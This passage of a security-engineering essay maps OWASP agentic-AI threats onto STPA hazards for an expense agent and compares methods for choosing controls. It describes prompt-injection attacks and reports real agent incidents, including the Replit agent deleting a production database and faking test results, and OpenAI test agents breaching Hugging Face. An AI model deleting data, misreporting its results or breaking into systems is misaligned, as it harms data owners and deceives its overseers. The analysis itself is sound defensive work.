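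The impact ratings are also hard to interpret without a defined loss. To test resource exhaustion, Zambare and colleagues replayed a recorded attack at 10,000 packets per second. The agent normally updated its dashboard every seven or eight seconds. The paper gives the delay during the attack as up to 13 seconds in one passage and as a roughly thirteenfold increase in another. Whether either delay justifies the top impact rating depends on what the network's owner could lose while waiting for an update.

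### Assessing each loss once

The alternative is to start from a loss, collect every chain that leads to it and assess them together. For L2, the disclosure of confidential data, the expense grid has three chains, from T1, T2 and T6. Suppose each chain has a 20% chance of succeeding in the next year, and a leak would cost the company £100,000. Suppose also that the company would pay this only once, because a second leak of the same records would do little further harm.

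Adding up the risk per entry gives 3 × 20% × £100,000 = £60,000. That is correct only if no two of the chains ever succeed in the same year. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the chances of the three chains, the chance of at least one leak lies within these limits:

max(*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃) ≤ P(at least one leak) ≤ min(1, *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃)

Here, MATRA's rule of taking the highest likelihood gives the lower limit of 20%, and adding the entries gives the upper limit of 60%. If the chains always succeed or fail together, the chance is 20%, for an expected cost of £20,000. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%, or £48,800. All three chains need the email tool to accept any address and the agent to treat what it reads in a claim as true, so the actual chance is probably below 48.8%. Testing would be needed to find out how far below.

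For L1, the analyst can add up the expected losses only if the entries describe separate payments. If the company pays two false claims of £5,000 each, for example, it loses £10,000. In the T10 example, one prompt injection floods the reviewers and gets a fraudulent transaction approved. An analyst who enters that transaction under T6 because of the injection, and again under T10 because of the tired reviewers, will count it twice.

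Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson (2021) give a small example of the same arrangement from vehicle security in *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0*, where they analyse a speed limiter for trucks under the ISO/SAE 21434 standard. They find four threats to the engine's control unit: a forged input signal, altered software, altered settings and a blocked response. The two kinds of damage are that the truck slows down when it shouldn't and that it fails to slow down when it should. Altered software and altered settings can each cause both, and the other two threats cause one each, which makes six links.

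Lautenbach and colleagues rate the impact of each kind of damage, whichever threat causes it. They rate unwanted slowing as Major, mainly because the truck may become inoperable and its owner may lose money across a whole fleet. Combining this rating with the feasibility of each attack gives risk values of 5 for the forged signal, 5 for altered software and 3 for altered settings. These values help decide which threat to deal with first. Adding them to get 13 would be meaningless, because the scale ends at 5 and all three values describe the same damage.

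Lautenbach and colleagues give each threat a single risk value and recommend using the highest impact and the highest feasibility among its links, so that nobody underestimates the threat. In a crosswalk, this can overstate the risk because the two highest ratings may come from different chains. Suppose one chain leads to severe damage with very low feasibility, which is a risk of 3 in their matrix, and another chain from the same threat leads to moderate damage with high feasibility, which is a 4. Combining the highest ratings gives severe damage with high feasibility, a 5, although no such chain exists. This is the same false path as in the two short tables, and it has the same remedy. The analyst should rate each chain as a whole and then take the highest result, which here is 4.

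Some methods for agents already work with whole chains. *ATAG* (2025) covers applications with several agents and defines an attack path as a series of steps from the attack surface to a final goal, where each step is a precondition of the next. It ranks paths by the product of the risk scores along them. A team using such a ranking should still group the paths by goal, because the five riskiest may all lead to the same leak. MATRA's trees are already grouped by impact, and Van hamme and colleagues limit what goes into each tree partly to prevent double counting when someone adds up the risks.

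### Choosing controls

The grid is most useful for comparing controls, provided the company doesn't just count the links that each one removes. Suppose it can afford one of three:

- Recipient allow-list: The email tool refuses any address that is not on a list kept by the finance department.
- Second approval: The payment system holds every claim above £200 until another person has approved it.
- Memory validation: Software checks each note against company records before the agent can save it.

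The allow-list, the second approval and memory validation would each cut three links. The allow-list breaks the chains from T1, T2 and T6 to H2, as long as the agent can't edit the list. The second approval breaks the chains from T1, T6 and T7 to H1, if the false claims in those rows are for more than £200. Memory validation breaks all three chains from T1. The table below shows how many links each hazard would have left. For comparison, it also includes a cheaper option, a role service that checks who authorised a new role.

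| Control | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | Links cut | Hazard closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Recipient allow-list | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | H2 |
| Second approval | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | None |
| Memory validation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | None |
| Role check | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | H4 |

"Closed" means that no threat in the grid still leads to the hazard. The allow-list closes H2 because it acts on the email itself, after every route has led to the same command. Memory validation acts where a threat enters, and it closes no hazard because at least one other threat can also cause each hazard that poisoned memory can cause. The second approval closes no hazard either, while the role check closes one by cutting a single link.

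The second approval leaves the T10 chain intact, because the people who give it can be as tired as the first reviewers. How much that matters depends on who is attacking. If the four chains to H1 were independent and each had a 20% chance of causing a false payment, cutting three would lower the chance of at least one false payment from 59% to 20%. A fraudster who can choose among the four would switch to flooding the reviewers and still have a 20% chance of success. The second approval does more against people who know only one method of attack, and against an agent that rushes claims to meet its own deadlines.

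A control can also worsen a problem in another column. The second approval sends more claims to people who may already have too many, so valid claims could take longer. After adding any control, the company should review the unsafe control actions again and check whether the new step can come too late or not at all.

To prevent H1, the company also has to address T10. OWASP's playbook for human review recommends several measures, and the grid helps the company choose among them. Automating low-risk approvals would shorten the queue, but the agent would then approve more claims alone, so T1 and T7 could affect more claims. Sorting the queue by risk would protect against H1, but small valid claims might wait at the back, which is H3. A limit on requests seems better here if it applies to each employee's claims rather than the whole queue. It would break both of T10's chains unless the attacker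 has many accounts.

With the second approval and this limit in place, H1 has no links left and H3 has only the one from T1. Adding memory validation would now close H3, although it closed no hazard on its own. A company that rejected memory validation in the first comparison should therefore reconsider it.

One foothold may still need a different control for each loss. In the MATRA case study, the developer's agent can run any query on the booking platform's database. Van hamme and colleagues describe a malicious web page that makes the agent run a query pairing every booking with every other, which overloads the database and takes the platform down. Limits on query time and resource use reduce that risk from 9 to 3. In another scenario, with no attacker, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, but the agent leaves out the "unpaid" condition and cancels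 the paid ones too. Read-only access reduces that risk from 6 to 3, but it wouldn't prevent theft of customer data, which requires only read access.

Read-only access would also stop the agent from cancelling bookings, which is what the developer wanted it for. Van hamme and colleagues offer an alternative, which is to have a person confirm each change before it takes effect. This probably suits the developer better, though it depends on the person noticing the missing word.

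The company can now prioritise its controls. It should begin with the loss that its stakeholders most want to avoid, find all the rows that lead to it, and look for a precondition that those rows share. A control that makes that precondition false, as the allow-list does for H2, is usually the best one to add first. If the rows share no precondition, the company needs a set of controls that together break every row. A cell may summarise several rows, so a control cuts a link only if it breaks all the rows behind the cell.

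The last step is to check the losses, because closing a hazard doesn't always prevent the loss it leads to. Suppose the company is most worried about L1. Closing H1 removes four of the five chains that lead to L1. The fifth goes from T3 through H4, where an agent with the payments role might be able to release money without the second approval. To remove that one, the company would have to add the role check or make the payment system apply the £200 rule to administrators too.

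## Threat entries that lead to no defined loss

In the expense agent's grid, the rows for T8 (Repudiation & Untraceability), T12 (Agent Communication Poisoning) and T13 (Rogue Agents) are empty. These entries are unmapped, meaning the analyst looked for a chain from each one to a defined loss and found none. An unmapped threat may be harmless in this system, the hazard analysis may lack a loss or a controller, or the harm may belong to another department.

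The grid has no rows for eight of OWASP's seventeen entries, because OWASP gives no example of them for this system. Nobody has looked for a chain from these eight yet, so they don't count as unmapped. T4, Resource Overload, would probably link to H3, because someone who floods the agent with claims could make valid ones miss their deadline. A company would have to check all eight before relying on its table. The counts below cover only the nine entries in the grid.

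### Questions for an unmapped entry

The analyst should ask the same questions about every unmapped entry, in the same order, and write down each answer. A colleague can then see how far the search went.

| Question | Answer to act on | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the system have the component that the threat needs? | No | "Component absent", and the change that would add it |
| 2. Does the threat need another entry before it can do harm? | Yes | "Step", and the number of the other entry |
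| 3. Does it weaken detection or response? | Yes | Who would have responded, and with which command |
| 4. Does the harm arise outside the system boundary? | Yes | "Outside the boundary", and the name of the other system's owner |
| 5. Is a loss missing from the list? | Yes | "Proposed loss", and the stakeholder who has to accept it |
| 6. Is there still no chain? | Yes | "Irrelevant", with a reason and a condition for reopening |

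If any answer produces a complete chain, the analyst adds the row to the crosswalk and the entry is no longer unmapped.

The question about the component comes first because its answer is a matter of fact. OWASP already groups its threats under questions of this kind about an agent's design. These questions are quick to answer, but for some threats the answer doesn't determine whether the threat applies. For example, OWASP lists T8 under planning, but an agent that follows a fixed script can lose its logs just as easily.

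It is safer to check which components each threat requires. T11 applies only to an agent that can write or run code. The expense agent can't, so the analyst records "component absent" and "reopen if the agent gets a code tool". If the missing component exists elsewhere in the company, the analyst should go straight to the boundary question.

Some threats do no harm until an attacker combines them with another. In one of OWASP's scenarios under T9, an attacker finds an agent's long-lived access token in badly configured cloud storage. The company loses nothing until the attacker uses the token to gain wider permissions, which is T3. The analyst can add a T3 row that starts with the stolen token and point to it from T9. The search should continue even after finding such a dependency, because a threat that depends on another may also hide what the other did.

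Threats to detection, such as erasing a log, are easy to overlook because they often take effect after the damage. The analyst should ask which person or program would have noticed the problem and how they would have responded. If there is an answer, the control structure may be missing that person or program as a controller. If there is none, erasing the log has no effect, and the useful finding is that nobody reads it.

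Whether a threat falls inside the boundary depends on where the harm arises, which may not be where people suffer it. Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing the boundary around the parts the designers have some control over. In their example of a nuclear power plant, the wind may carry radioactive material to a nearby city. The wind and the city are outside the boundary, but the release is a state of the plant, so the analysis has to cover it. A threat is outside the boundary only if both the harmful state and the command that leads to it belong to another system. The analyst should then tell that system's owner and record the owner's name, because otherwise everyone may assume that somebody else is dealing with the threat.

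The question of whether a loss is missing comes late because an analyst can invent a loss to fit any threat. If it came first, the answer would nearly always be "yes", and the analyst might never notice a missing controller.

The remaining explanation is that the threat is irrelevant. Suppose an employee discovers that the expense agent will write limericks if a claim form asks for them. This falls under T2, Tool Misuse. The agent has the necessary component, the trick helps no other attack and hides nothing, and it all happens inside the boundary. The head of finance doesn't mind. The analyst could write, "This scenario is irrelevant because the cost is trivial and the poems contain no company data. Reopen it if the agent starts writing to customers." This closes only that scenario. T2 as a whole isn't irrelevant, because that would require every scenario the analyst could write for it to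 be irrelevant, and T2 already has a link to H2.

The condition for reopening an entry should be an event that somebody would notice, because "reopen if circumstances change" gives nobody a reason to look at the entry again.

### Erased logs and false reports

In OWASP's T8 example for the expense system, an attacker gets a logging agent to remove fraudulent transactions from the log. In the T12 example, an attacker exploits badly configured communication between agents to produce fake reconciliation reports that hide unauthorised withdrawals. A reconciliation report compares a company's own records with the money that has left its account.

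Suppose the expense system also has a logging agent that records every payment and a reporting agent that sends the finance team a weekly reconciliation report. The finance team can freeze payments if something looks wrong. All of this is inside the boundary.

Both threats weaken detection, and both depend on another threat, since an attacker has nothing to hide until somebody has obtained money some other way. The analyst can either treat bad records as a loss in themselves or trace what the finance team does when its records are bad.

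#### Adding a loss

To treat bad records as a loss, the analyst proposes one loss and one hazard:

- L4: The company cannot account for payments it has made.
- H5: The system's payment records are false or missing [L4].

L4 makes sense if missing records would hurt the company even when nobody has stolen anything. OWASP describes such a scenario under T8, with no attacker and no missing money. An agent in a regulated industry keeps incomplete audit trails because its logging fails, so nobody can verify that its decisions followed the rules, and the organisation faces legal risk.

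Two more unsafe control actions complete the chains. Under T8, the logging agent deletes the record of a payment (U7). Under T12, the reporting agent issues a report that leaves out a withdrawal (U8). Both lead to H5.

H5 also adds a column to the grid, and the analyst has to check the other seven entries against it. T1 doesn't lead to H5, because the expense agent's notes influence its approvals but not the payment log. T3 doesn't either, if neither administrator role can edit the log. If none of the remaining five leads to H5, the grid goes from 10 links to 12.

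The disadvantage is that the table still doesn't connect erased logs with stolen money. Someone who looks up the threats that lead to L1, paying money the company does not owe, won't find T8 or T12. But an unnoticed fraud can continue for months, and the company may care more about that than about the state of its records.

#### Adding a controller

The alternative is to add the finance team to the control structure as a controller, which requires no new loss or hazard. The team's command is Freeze, and its feedback is the log and the reconciliation reports.

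The finance team also has a process model, which Leveson and Thomas call a mental model when the controller is a person. Because its feedback is false, the team believes every withdrawal matches a genuine claim. It therefore does not issue Freeze while the system is paying false claims (U9), and the system pays more of them (H1). This links both T8 and T12 to H1.

The rows for these links need to state the precondition that another threat is getting false claims approved. This helps the company choose controls. A second approval and a limit on each employee's claims together removed every link to H1 from the original grid. They would remove these two links as well, because the finance team would have no false claims to miss. Stating the precondition also helps readers avoid counting the same money twice.

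Adding a controller takes more work than adding a loss, because the analyst has to examine its commands for every kind of unsafe control action. For example, the finance team might freeze valid payments (U10). An attacker could cause this by faking a shortfall in a report or by deleting the records of genuine payments, so that the withdrawals look unexplained. Employees would then wait past the deadline for their money (H3). That gives T8 and T12 two links each and brings the total to 14. The analyst still has to consider a freeze that comes too late or ends too soon.

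This approach also doesn't cover the harm from missing records when there has been no fraud, and it has trouble with a fraud that happens only once. By the time the attacker erases the record of a single false claim, the system has already paid it and has no further payment to freeze.

A constraint can cover the single fraud. Leveson and Thomas allow constraints on what must happen after a hazard occurs. If two aircraft come too close, for instance, somebody must detect it and keep them from colliding. A similar constraint for the expense system could require the finance team to find out about a paid false claim in time to recover the money. Erasing the record violates that constraint even if the attacker never submits another claim.

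| | Add L4 and H5 | Add the finance team |
|---|---|---|
| New links | T8 and T12 to H5 | T8 and T12 to H1 and H3 |
| Total links | 12 | 14 |
| Harm it covers | Payments that nobody can account for, with or without theft | Continuing fraud and frozen valid claims |
| Harm it misses | Money lost because nobody noticed the fraud | Missing records without fraud; a single fraud, unless the analyst adds a constraint |
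| Main cost | A stakeholder has to accept the loss, and the analyst has to check a new column | The analyst has to examine all of the finance team's commands |

The choice depends mainly on whether missing records would matter to the company if no money were missing. If they would, L4 belongs on the list, and the company can also add the finance team later. The grid would then have 16 links. If missing records matter only because they conceal theft, L4 largely duplicates L1, and the company would describe the problem better by adding the finance team. A company with an outside auditor will probably want L4.

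The two threats need different controls under either choice. OWASP recommends signed logs that nobody can alter, which would prevent U7 but not U8, because the reporting agent could still write a false report from a correct log. Someone in the finance team could discover both by comparing the bank's statement with the original claims, without relying on either agent.

### The payroll example

In OWASP's example of T13, a compromised human resources agent grants fraudulent salary increases and the payroll system pays them. The expense system has no such agent, but the company does, so the analyst asks whether the harm falls within the system boundary. It does not, because it arises in payroll, which the designers of the expense system do not control.

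A fraudulent salary is money the company does not owe, so L1 already covers it. The analysis lacks a matching hazard, because H1 to H5 all describe the expense system. The analyst could widen H1 from "a false claim" to "any false payment", but the expense team would then be responsible for a system it can't change.

Before recording T13 as outside the boundary, the analyst should check whether it could do harm inside the expense system in some other way. In one of OWASP's general scenarios, a rogue agent impersonates a financial approval agent and injects fraudulent transactions. That could lead to H1 if the payment system accepted approvals from any agent. But suppose it accepts them only from the expense agent and named reviewers, and the human resources agent can't access their accounts or send messages to the expense agent. Then the human resources agent couldn't cause H1 this way. A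 compromised logging agent could also count as a rogue agent, but the analyst has already recorded that attack under T8.

T13 therefore stays unmapped, with a record such as this:

"T13 is outside the boundary because the harm arises in payroll. It was sent to the head of payroll on 6 October 2026. It should be reopened when the boundary includes payroll, for example if the company starts paying expenses together with salaries."

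If the boundary changes, the analyst can add a hazard such as "The system pays a salary that nobody has approved [L1]" and look for the commands that could cause it. Meanwhile, the head of payroll should confirm that somebody is examining the threat. Payroll may have no hazard analysis of its own, so the expense team's note could be the only record of the problem.

### Who decides the loss list

Leveson and Thomas write that management, regulations or customers may define the losses, and they accept any loss that is unacceptable to any stakeholder. The rule is broad, but someone still has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, and whoever pays for the analysis often makes that decision.

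The company's first three losses cover its money (L1), its confidential data (L2) and its employees (L3). None of them covers the hotel whose invoices the agent learned to distrust under T1, so the crosswalk records the employees who wait for their money but not the business the hotel loses if they start staying somewhere else.

A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines and replace credentials (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI said that the incident affected none of its own customer data, products or services (Avcioglu, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, 2026). A loss list that covered only OpenAI's customer data, products and services would have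 omitted the harm to Hugging Face, even though California later sued OpenAI over the incident, alleging that it had endangered the public (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

An analyst who misreads the boundary question can make such an omission worse. If the company's own agent gives the harmful command, the harm arises inside the boundary, even though the damage is on somebody else's servers. The analyst should then ask whether a loss is missing, but may instead answer "outside the boundary" because of where the damage is.

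Outsiders are rarely present when a company draws up its list, so somebody has to represent them. The legal department could do this, or a customer whose contract requires it. The analyst can help by asking whom each of the agent's tools could affect outside the company. The expense agent's email tool alone could affect customers and anyone else whose details are in the records.

A safety analyst may have the opposite worry, that the list of losses will become too long. L4 came up only because T8 and T12 had no links. If the company adds a loss for every leftover entry, the catalogue will determine the analysis, and its next edition will lead to more losses. The company would then no longer have the short, stable list that made it worth starting from losses.

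An analyst can propose a loss, but only a stakeholder can accept it. The analyst can use the catalogue to find a question, but the stakeholder has to answer it. The analyst should ask it without mentioning the threat: "Suppose no money is missing, but nobody can show where last quarter's payments went. Is that acceptable?" The analyst can reject some proposals without asking a stakeholder. "The log is erased" is a cause rather than a loss. "Agents send each other false messages" isn't a loss either, because nobody at the company values those messages for their own sake.

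This safeguard is weaker than it seems, because a stakeholder can agree to another loss in the meeting without giving anything up. Asking stakeholders to rank the losses helps. A head of finance who ranks L4 above late payments to employees probably does consider it a loss, but one who ranks it last and wouldn't spend anything to prevent it may have agreed only to be polite.

Stakeholders may also disagree. If the head of finance rejects L4 and the auditor wants it, the handbook's rule is to include it, because one stakeholder is enough. The company can still give L4 a low priority. That is usually a less serious mistake than leaving it out, which would remove T8 and T12 from view again. If the company excludes a loss, Leveson and Thomas advise documenting the exclusion. The record should state who decided and why, particularly when the people who would suffer the loss had no say.

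If the head of finance accepts L4, the analyst should note that the proposal came from T8 and T12, so that nobody later cites their fit with H5 as evidence that the hazard analysis was complete. The analyst can also quickly check that H5 is more than a renamed threat by looking for a cause that involves no attacker. A full disk would be one, because the logging agent could no longer save new records.

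## Hazards that no threat entry explains

A full disk can lead to H5 (false or missing payment records), but the crosswalk has no row for it. Every row starts with an entry in OWASP's catalogue, and none of the seventeen entries covers an ordinary breakdown. To find such omissions, the analyst has to start with the hazards and unsafe control actions instead and ask what could cause each one.

An empty column would be an obvious sign, but the expense agent's grid has no empty columns. H2, for example, has links from T1, T2 and T6, so it looks well explained. All three links describe attacks, and none covers an agent that confuses two customers with the same surname and emails one of them the other's records. The analyst therefore has to check each unsafe control action for causes with an attacker and causes without one:

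| Unsafe control action | Threat entries in the grid | A possible cause without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| U1: approves a false claim | T1, T7 | The agent takes a hotel's quotation for a receipt |
| U2: emails records to an unapproved recipient | T1, T2, T6 | The agent confuses two customers with the same surname |
| U3: does not send a claim above the limit to a reviewer | T6 | The agent splits a long hotel bill into nights, each below the limit |
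| U4: sends the reviewer too many claims | T10 | Most employees submit their claims in the last week of the year |
| U5: takes an administrator role it does not need | T3 | The agent gets a "permission denied" message and asks for a wider role |
| U6: does not approve a valid claim | T1 | The photograph of the receipt is too blurred to read |

Filling in the right-hand column required no security knowledge, and someone who has processed expense claims for a few years could probably double its length.

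### A test for unexplained hazards

A hazard or unsafe control action may have no threat entry because its cause is accidental, the catalogue has a gap, or the analyst misstated the hazard or action. The following questions help tell these apart.

| Question | Answer | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is it a state this system can reach, or a command it can give, that could lead to a listed loss? | No | Reword or remove it, then search the catalogue again |
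| 2. Could it happen if everyone involved were honest and careful? | Yes | Write the loss scenario and mark it "accidental" |
| 3. Could somebody cause it on purpose? | Yes | Search every entry; add the missing link, or record a gap |
| 4. Are the answers to 2 and 3 both "no"? | Yes | Write "cause unknown", keep the hazard and ask the system's designer |

The analyst checks the wording first because a badly worded hazard can make a matching threat entry hard to see. For example, no threat entry leads directly to "The company fails its audit", because failing an audit is closer to a loss than to a state of the expense system. If the analyst rewrites the hazard as "The system's payment records are false or missing", T8 and T12 both fit.

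The analyst should ask about attackers even after finding an accidental cause, since one unsafe control action can have both. Suppose the company wants to pay employees on time, so it adds a rule that the system approves any claim that has waited two days for a reviewer. The reviewer might then not reject a false claim before the time limit, which is a new unsafe control action (U11) and leads to H1. This can happen by accident if the reviewer is ill and somebody has submitted the same train ticket twice. An employee can also cause it deliberately by submitting a false claim on the Friday evening before a long weekend.

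T10 comes closest to the Friday claim, but it covers reviewers who have too much to check, and this reviewer is away. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a version of the attack in which the attacker submits a risky request on a Friday and a two-hour timeout approves it long before Monday. The paper recommends that requests be rejected on timeout or passed to someone else. Rejection would make valid claims late (H3), so the expense system should pass them on. The analyst can record the attack as ORG-T1, the company's own addition to the catalogue.

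If the analyst finds no cause of either sort, the hazard still stays in the analysis. STPA defines a hazard by what it can lead to, and failing to find a cause doesn't show that none exists.

### The cancelled bookings

Van hamme and colleagues trace how the booking platform's agent could cancel paid bookings when the developer wanted to cancel only old, unpaid ones. The agent's database command includes the age condition but not the payment condition. The command is valid, so the database runs it. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment software tries to refund completed transactions, and the revenue figures are wrong.

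The unsafe control action is that the agent cancels bookings that customers have paid for. Everyone involved was honest, so the scenario is accidental. An attacker could also get the agent to give the same command, for example through hidden instructions in a support email, and T2 or T6 would cover that attack. A grid would therefore link this hazard to T2 or T6, and readers could easily overlook the accidental scenario.

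No OWASP entry fits the accident itself. T5 covers false information that spreads from one step to the next, whereas here a single command causes all the damage. T7 can apply without malicious input, but OWASP distinguishes it from "random error or prompt failure", which fairly describes a forgotten condition.

MATRA can still rate the accident, because it replaces the attacker's capability with the inherent likelihood of the error. The accident happens only if the agent writes a wrong command and the database executes it. Van hamme and colleagues rate the likelihood of the first as Moderate and of the second as High, because the agent can change any record. The scenario takes the lower rating, Moderate, which combines with a High impact to give a risk of 6. If the agent has a read-only database role, the database rejects the command, so the likelihood falls to Low and the risk to 3.

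The 6 depends on two choices that a reader could miss. One is the impact. The case study rates accidental corruption of the database as Moderate and deliberate corruption as High, but MATRA gives each scenario the highest rating from any source. The other is the likelihood. In MATRA's general matrix, a Moderate starting value with no effective control becomes High, but for this accident Van hamme and colleagues keep it at Moderate. Different choices would give these scores for the default settings:

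| Likelihood | Impact High, as for an attack | Impact Moderate, as for an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Kept at Moderate | 6 | 4 |
| High, from the general matrix | 9 | 6 |

Keeping the likelihood at Moderate makes sense because a missing safeguard doesn't make the agent forget conditions more often. The High impact is reasonable because losing a paid booking harms the customer just as much when the cause is an accident as when it is an attack. The score of 6 is therefore defensible, but a team that copies the method should decide both points before comparing accidents with attacks.

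The network sandbox, which blocked one route for stolen data, doesn't help here because the agent needs the database to do its job. If a person has to confirm each change instead, the confirmation screen should show the effect of the command as well as its text. "This will cancel 412 bookings, of which 365 are paid" is harder to overlook than a missing condition in a line of code. The hazard also suggests a constraint on the database, which could block the cancellation of any paid booking unless it receives a separate instruction. This would stop both the mistake and the hidden instruction.

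### The Replit deletion

A similar accident happened to a real database in July 2025. According to OWASP, a coding agent made by the software company Replit hallucinated a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results to hide the failure. OWASP attributes this to poor separation between test and production systems, tools that ran outside a sandbox, and prompts that the agent carried out without validation.

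OWASP files the Replit incident under T17, Supply Chain Compromise, next to the tampering with Amazon's coding assistant, although its account of the incident mentions no attacker and no tampered component. The classification has some basis, because T17's definition includes "otherwise harmful components" and a coding agent is a component that customers get from a supplier. But it leads readers to the wrong controls. Most of OWASP's mitigations for T17, such as digital signatures and component inventories, help a customer confirm that a component is genuine, and a genuine agent can still delete a database. Running agents in isolated environments is the only T17 mitigation that clearly addresses the causes OWASP gives for the incident.

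A team that copies OWASP's classification into its crosswalk may mark "production data deleted" as a supply-chain matter, check every signature, and still leave the agent with access to the production database. A safer crosswalk would include a row for the accident, in which the agent deletes a database that is in use, and keep T17 as a cross-reference for people who look up the incident in OWASP's catalogue.

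The false test results need their own row because they could delay whoever would have restored the data. The phrase "to hide the failure" also gives the agent a motive, which affects the classification. T7 applies if the agent was concealing the deletion, but if it invented the results the same way it had invented the database, this was a second accident. The row can record that the results were false and leave the motive open until somebody has read the agent's logs.

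### Commands that come late or never

People who start from attacks tend to think about what an attacker could make the agent do. A command that the agent fails to give is harder to think of. It is also harder to spot afterwards, because it leaves no log entry and only someone who knows the command was due can notice that it is missing. STPA compensates by requiring the analyst to consider whether each command could be withheld or mistimed, even if no one has thought of how that could happen.

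Eight of the 66 general scenarios in OWASP's threat catalogue describe delay or overload: all four under T4 and one each under T6, T12, T13 and T14. In the T6 scenario, an attacker traps an agent in endless self-analysis so that it can't make decisions in time. In the T12 scenario, an attacker slows down the messages between agents.

Other scenarios involve withheld actions without any overload. Under T1, an attacker gradually trains a security agent to treat attacks as normal, so it doesn't raise the alarm. A scenario under T3 involves a command applied for too long, which is probably the type that analysts forget most often. In that scenario, an attacker gets an agent to take temporary administrator rights and then keeps them.

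The gap is narrower than the general claim suggests. All eight delay scenarios begin with an attacker or a rogue agent, and most of them slow down or block a whole system. The catalogue has less on single commands that are never issued while everything else works normally, such as when the theatre's agent fails to reserve seats for one customer. It also has little on unintended delays. For example, none of OWASP's nine examples for the expense agent ends in a late payment, and the analyst added both links to H3 in the grid. Yet employees would probably complain about late payment before any other failure.

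To find these cases, the analyst can write down when each command is due and who would notice first if it didn't come. For example, the expense agent has to approve a valid claim before the payment deadline. If it doesn't, the employee will notice first, perhaps three weeks later when the credit card bill arrives. This also reveals a flaw in the control structure, because nobody inside the system receives a list of pending claims.

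### Comparing methods on one system

Much of the case for starting from hazards rests on argument and single examples. Yu, Wagner and Luo (2021) went further in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* by comparing two methods on the same system, a digital key that lets a driver lock and unlock a car with a phone. The methods were STPA-Sec and their own variant, STPA-DFSec, which follows the data through the system instead of the commands.

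Both analyses start from the same two losses and the same three vulnerabilities, STPA-Sec's term for hazards. The vulnerabilities are that the wrong people can control the doors, that the right people can't, and that sensitive information leaks. STPA-Sec then examines commands, such as the phone registering with the server, while STPA-DFSec examines the functions that process data, such as encrypting a message with the server's public key. For each function, the analyst asks what happens if it doesn't run, runs wrongly or takes too long. The analyst then looks for causes in five places, from inputs to data links, as in the earlier analysis of car software updates.

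In the published examples, STPA-Sec gives two insecure versions of the registration command and seven causes, while STPA-DFSec gives four insecure versions of the encryption function and six causes. These counts don't show which method finds more, because encryption is only one of several functions that registration uses. Yu and colleagues instead matched causes across the two methods. The STPA-Sec cause "the phone's software is modified maliciously" corresponds to three in STPA-DFSec: a function that an attacker bypasses, a forged key and an altered algorithm. Conversely, one fault in a function can affect several commands, since registering, logging in and locking the doors all use encryption.

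*Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, an earlier version of the work, reports that STPA-DFSec matched every cause STPA-Sec found and identified at least one that STPA-Sec missed. In that case, somebody uses up the computing resources, so a function exceeds its time limit. The published article drops the claim of a complete match and presents the methods as complementary. STPA-DFSec identifies where in the data processing something goes wrong, while STPA-Sec identifies what the driver was trying to do at the time.

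The STPA-Sec analysis identified a registration that exceeds its time limit as an unsafe command and listed three causes, but missed resource exhaustion. Checking OWASP's catalogue would have revealed that cause under T4. This supports using a hazard analysis to find unsafe commands and a threat list to find more of their causes.

The same people carried out both analyses in the comparison, and they had invented one of the methods. This removes differences in skill, but what they learned from one analysis could influence the other, and they acknowledge that doing both may have affected the results. They also excluded development errors and random hardware failures, so the comparison can't show which method is better at finding accidents.

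Yu and colleagues argue that threat-led methods work well against known threats but may overlook new ones. The digital key example doesn't test that argument, because STPA-DFSec is itself a form of STPA and so the example doesn't compare a hazard-led method with a threat-led one. Yu and colleagues also discuss a 2018 study in which Wei and Madnick analysed software updates for cars with STPA-Sec and with CHASSIS, a method based on diagrams of how people use and misuse a system. According to the earlier version of Yu and colleagues' paper, STPA-Sec found more hazards. But CHASSIS also starts from the system, and a count of hazards favours a method whose purpose is to list them.

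Yu and colleagues report that Torkildson, Li and Johnsen found that STPA-Sec can overlook essential security issues, and recommended combining it with threat models based on data flows. STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six types of threat, is often used in such models. Threat-led and hazard-led methods may therefore each find problems that the other misses.

A comparison between STPA and STRIDE should use several teams per method, which would help to separate the effects of the methods from those of the people. With one team per method, a finding that appears in only one analysis doesn't show that the other method would have missed it, because a different team using that method might have found it. Somebody outside the teams should then merge the findings, remove the method labels and judge which findings could lead to a loss. A raw count would favour teams that split problems more finely. The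 comparison would also have to include accidents, or it would ignore any that STPA found.

### How much the frameworks cover

Nguyen and colleagues measured how well 16 security frameworks cover the threats to multi-agent systems. They wrote an 86-chapter technical description of these systems, then prompted a language model to look for threats in each part, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A certified specialist did an initial review, and the final list has 193 items in nine categories. They scored each framework on each item, giving 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation.

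OWASP ranked first, scoring at least 2 on 126 of the 193 items (65.3%) and 3 on only 28. Its average was 1.798. Two frameworks tied for second at 62.2%, and the lowest reached 6.2%. But the OWASP score covers a suite of five documents, including the Top 10 and MAESTRO. The seventeen threat entries would probably score lower on their own, so the 65.3% figure does not apply to a crosswalk based on those entries.

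Nguyen and colleagues' own scores contradict the claim in their abstract that no framework covers a majority of any category. OWASP averages 2.16 on the 19 items about identity and provenance. Scores run from 1 to 3, so at least 11 of the 19 items must have scored 2 or more to produce that average.

Non-determinism has the lowest average score across all the frameworks, at 1.231. This category covers agents that behave differently from one run to the next, which is close to the unprompted errors in the booking and Replit cases. The low score is only weak evidence that security frameworks offer little help with failures that involve no attacker. Some items in the category concern specialised planning techniques that few companies use, and two of those are among the five items that no framework covers. Many such items would lower the average even if the frameworks dealt well with common errors.

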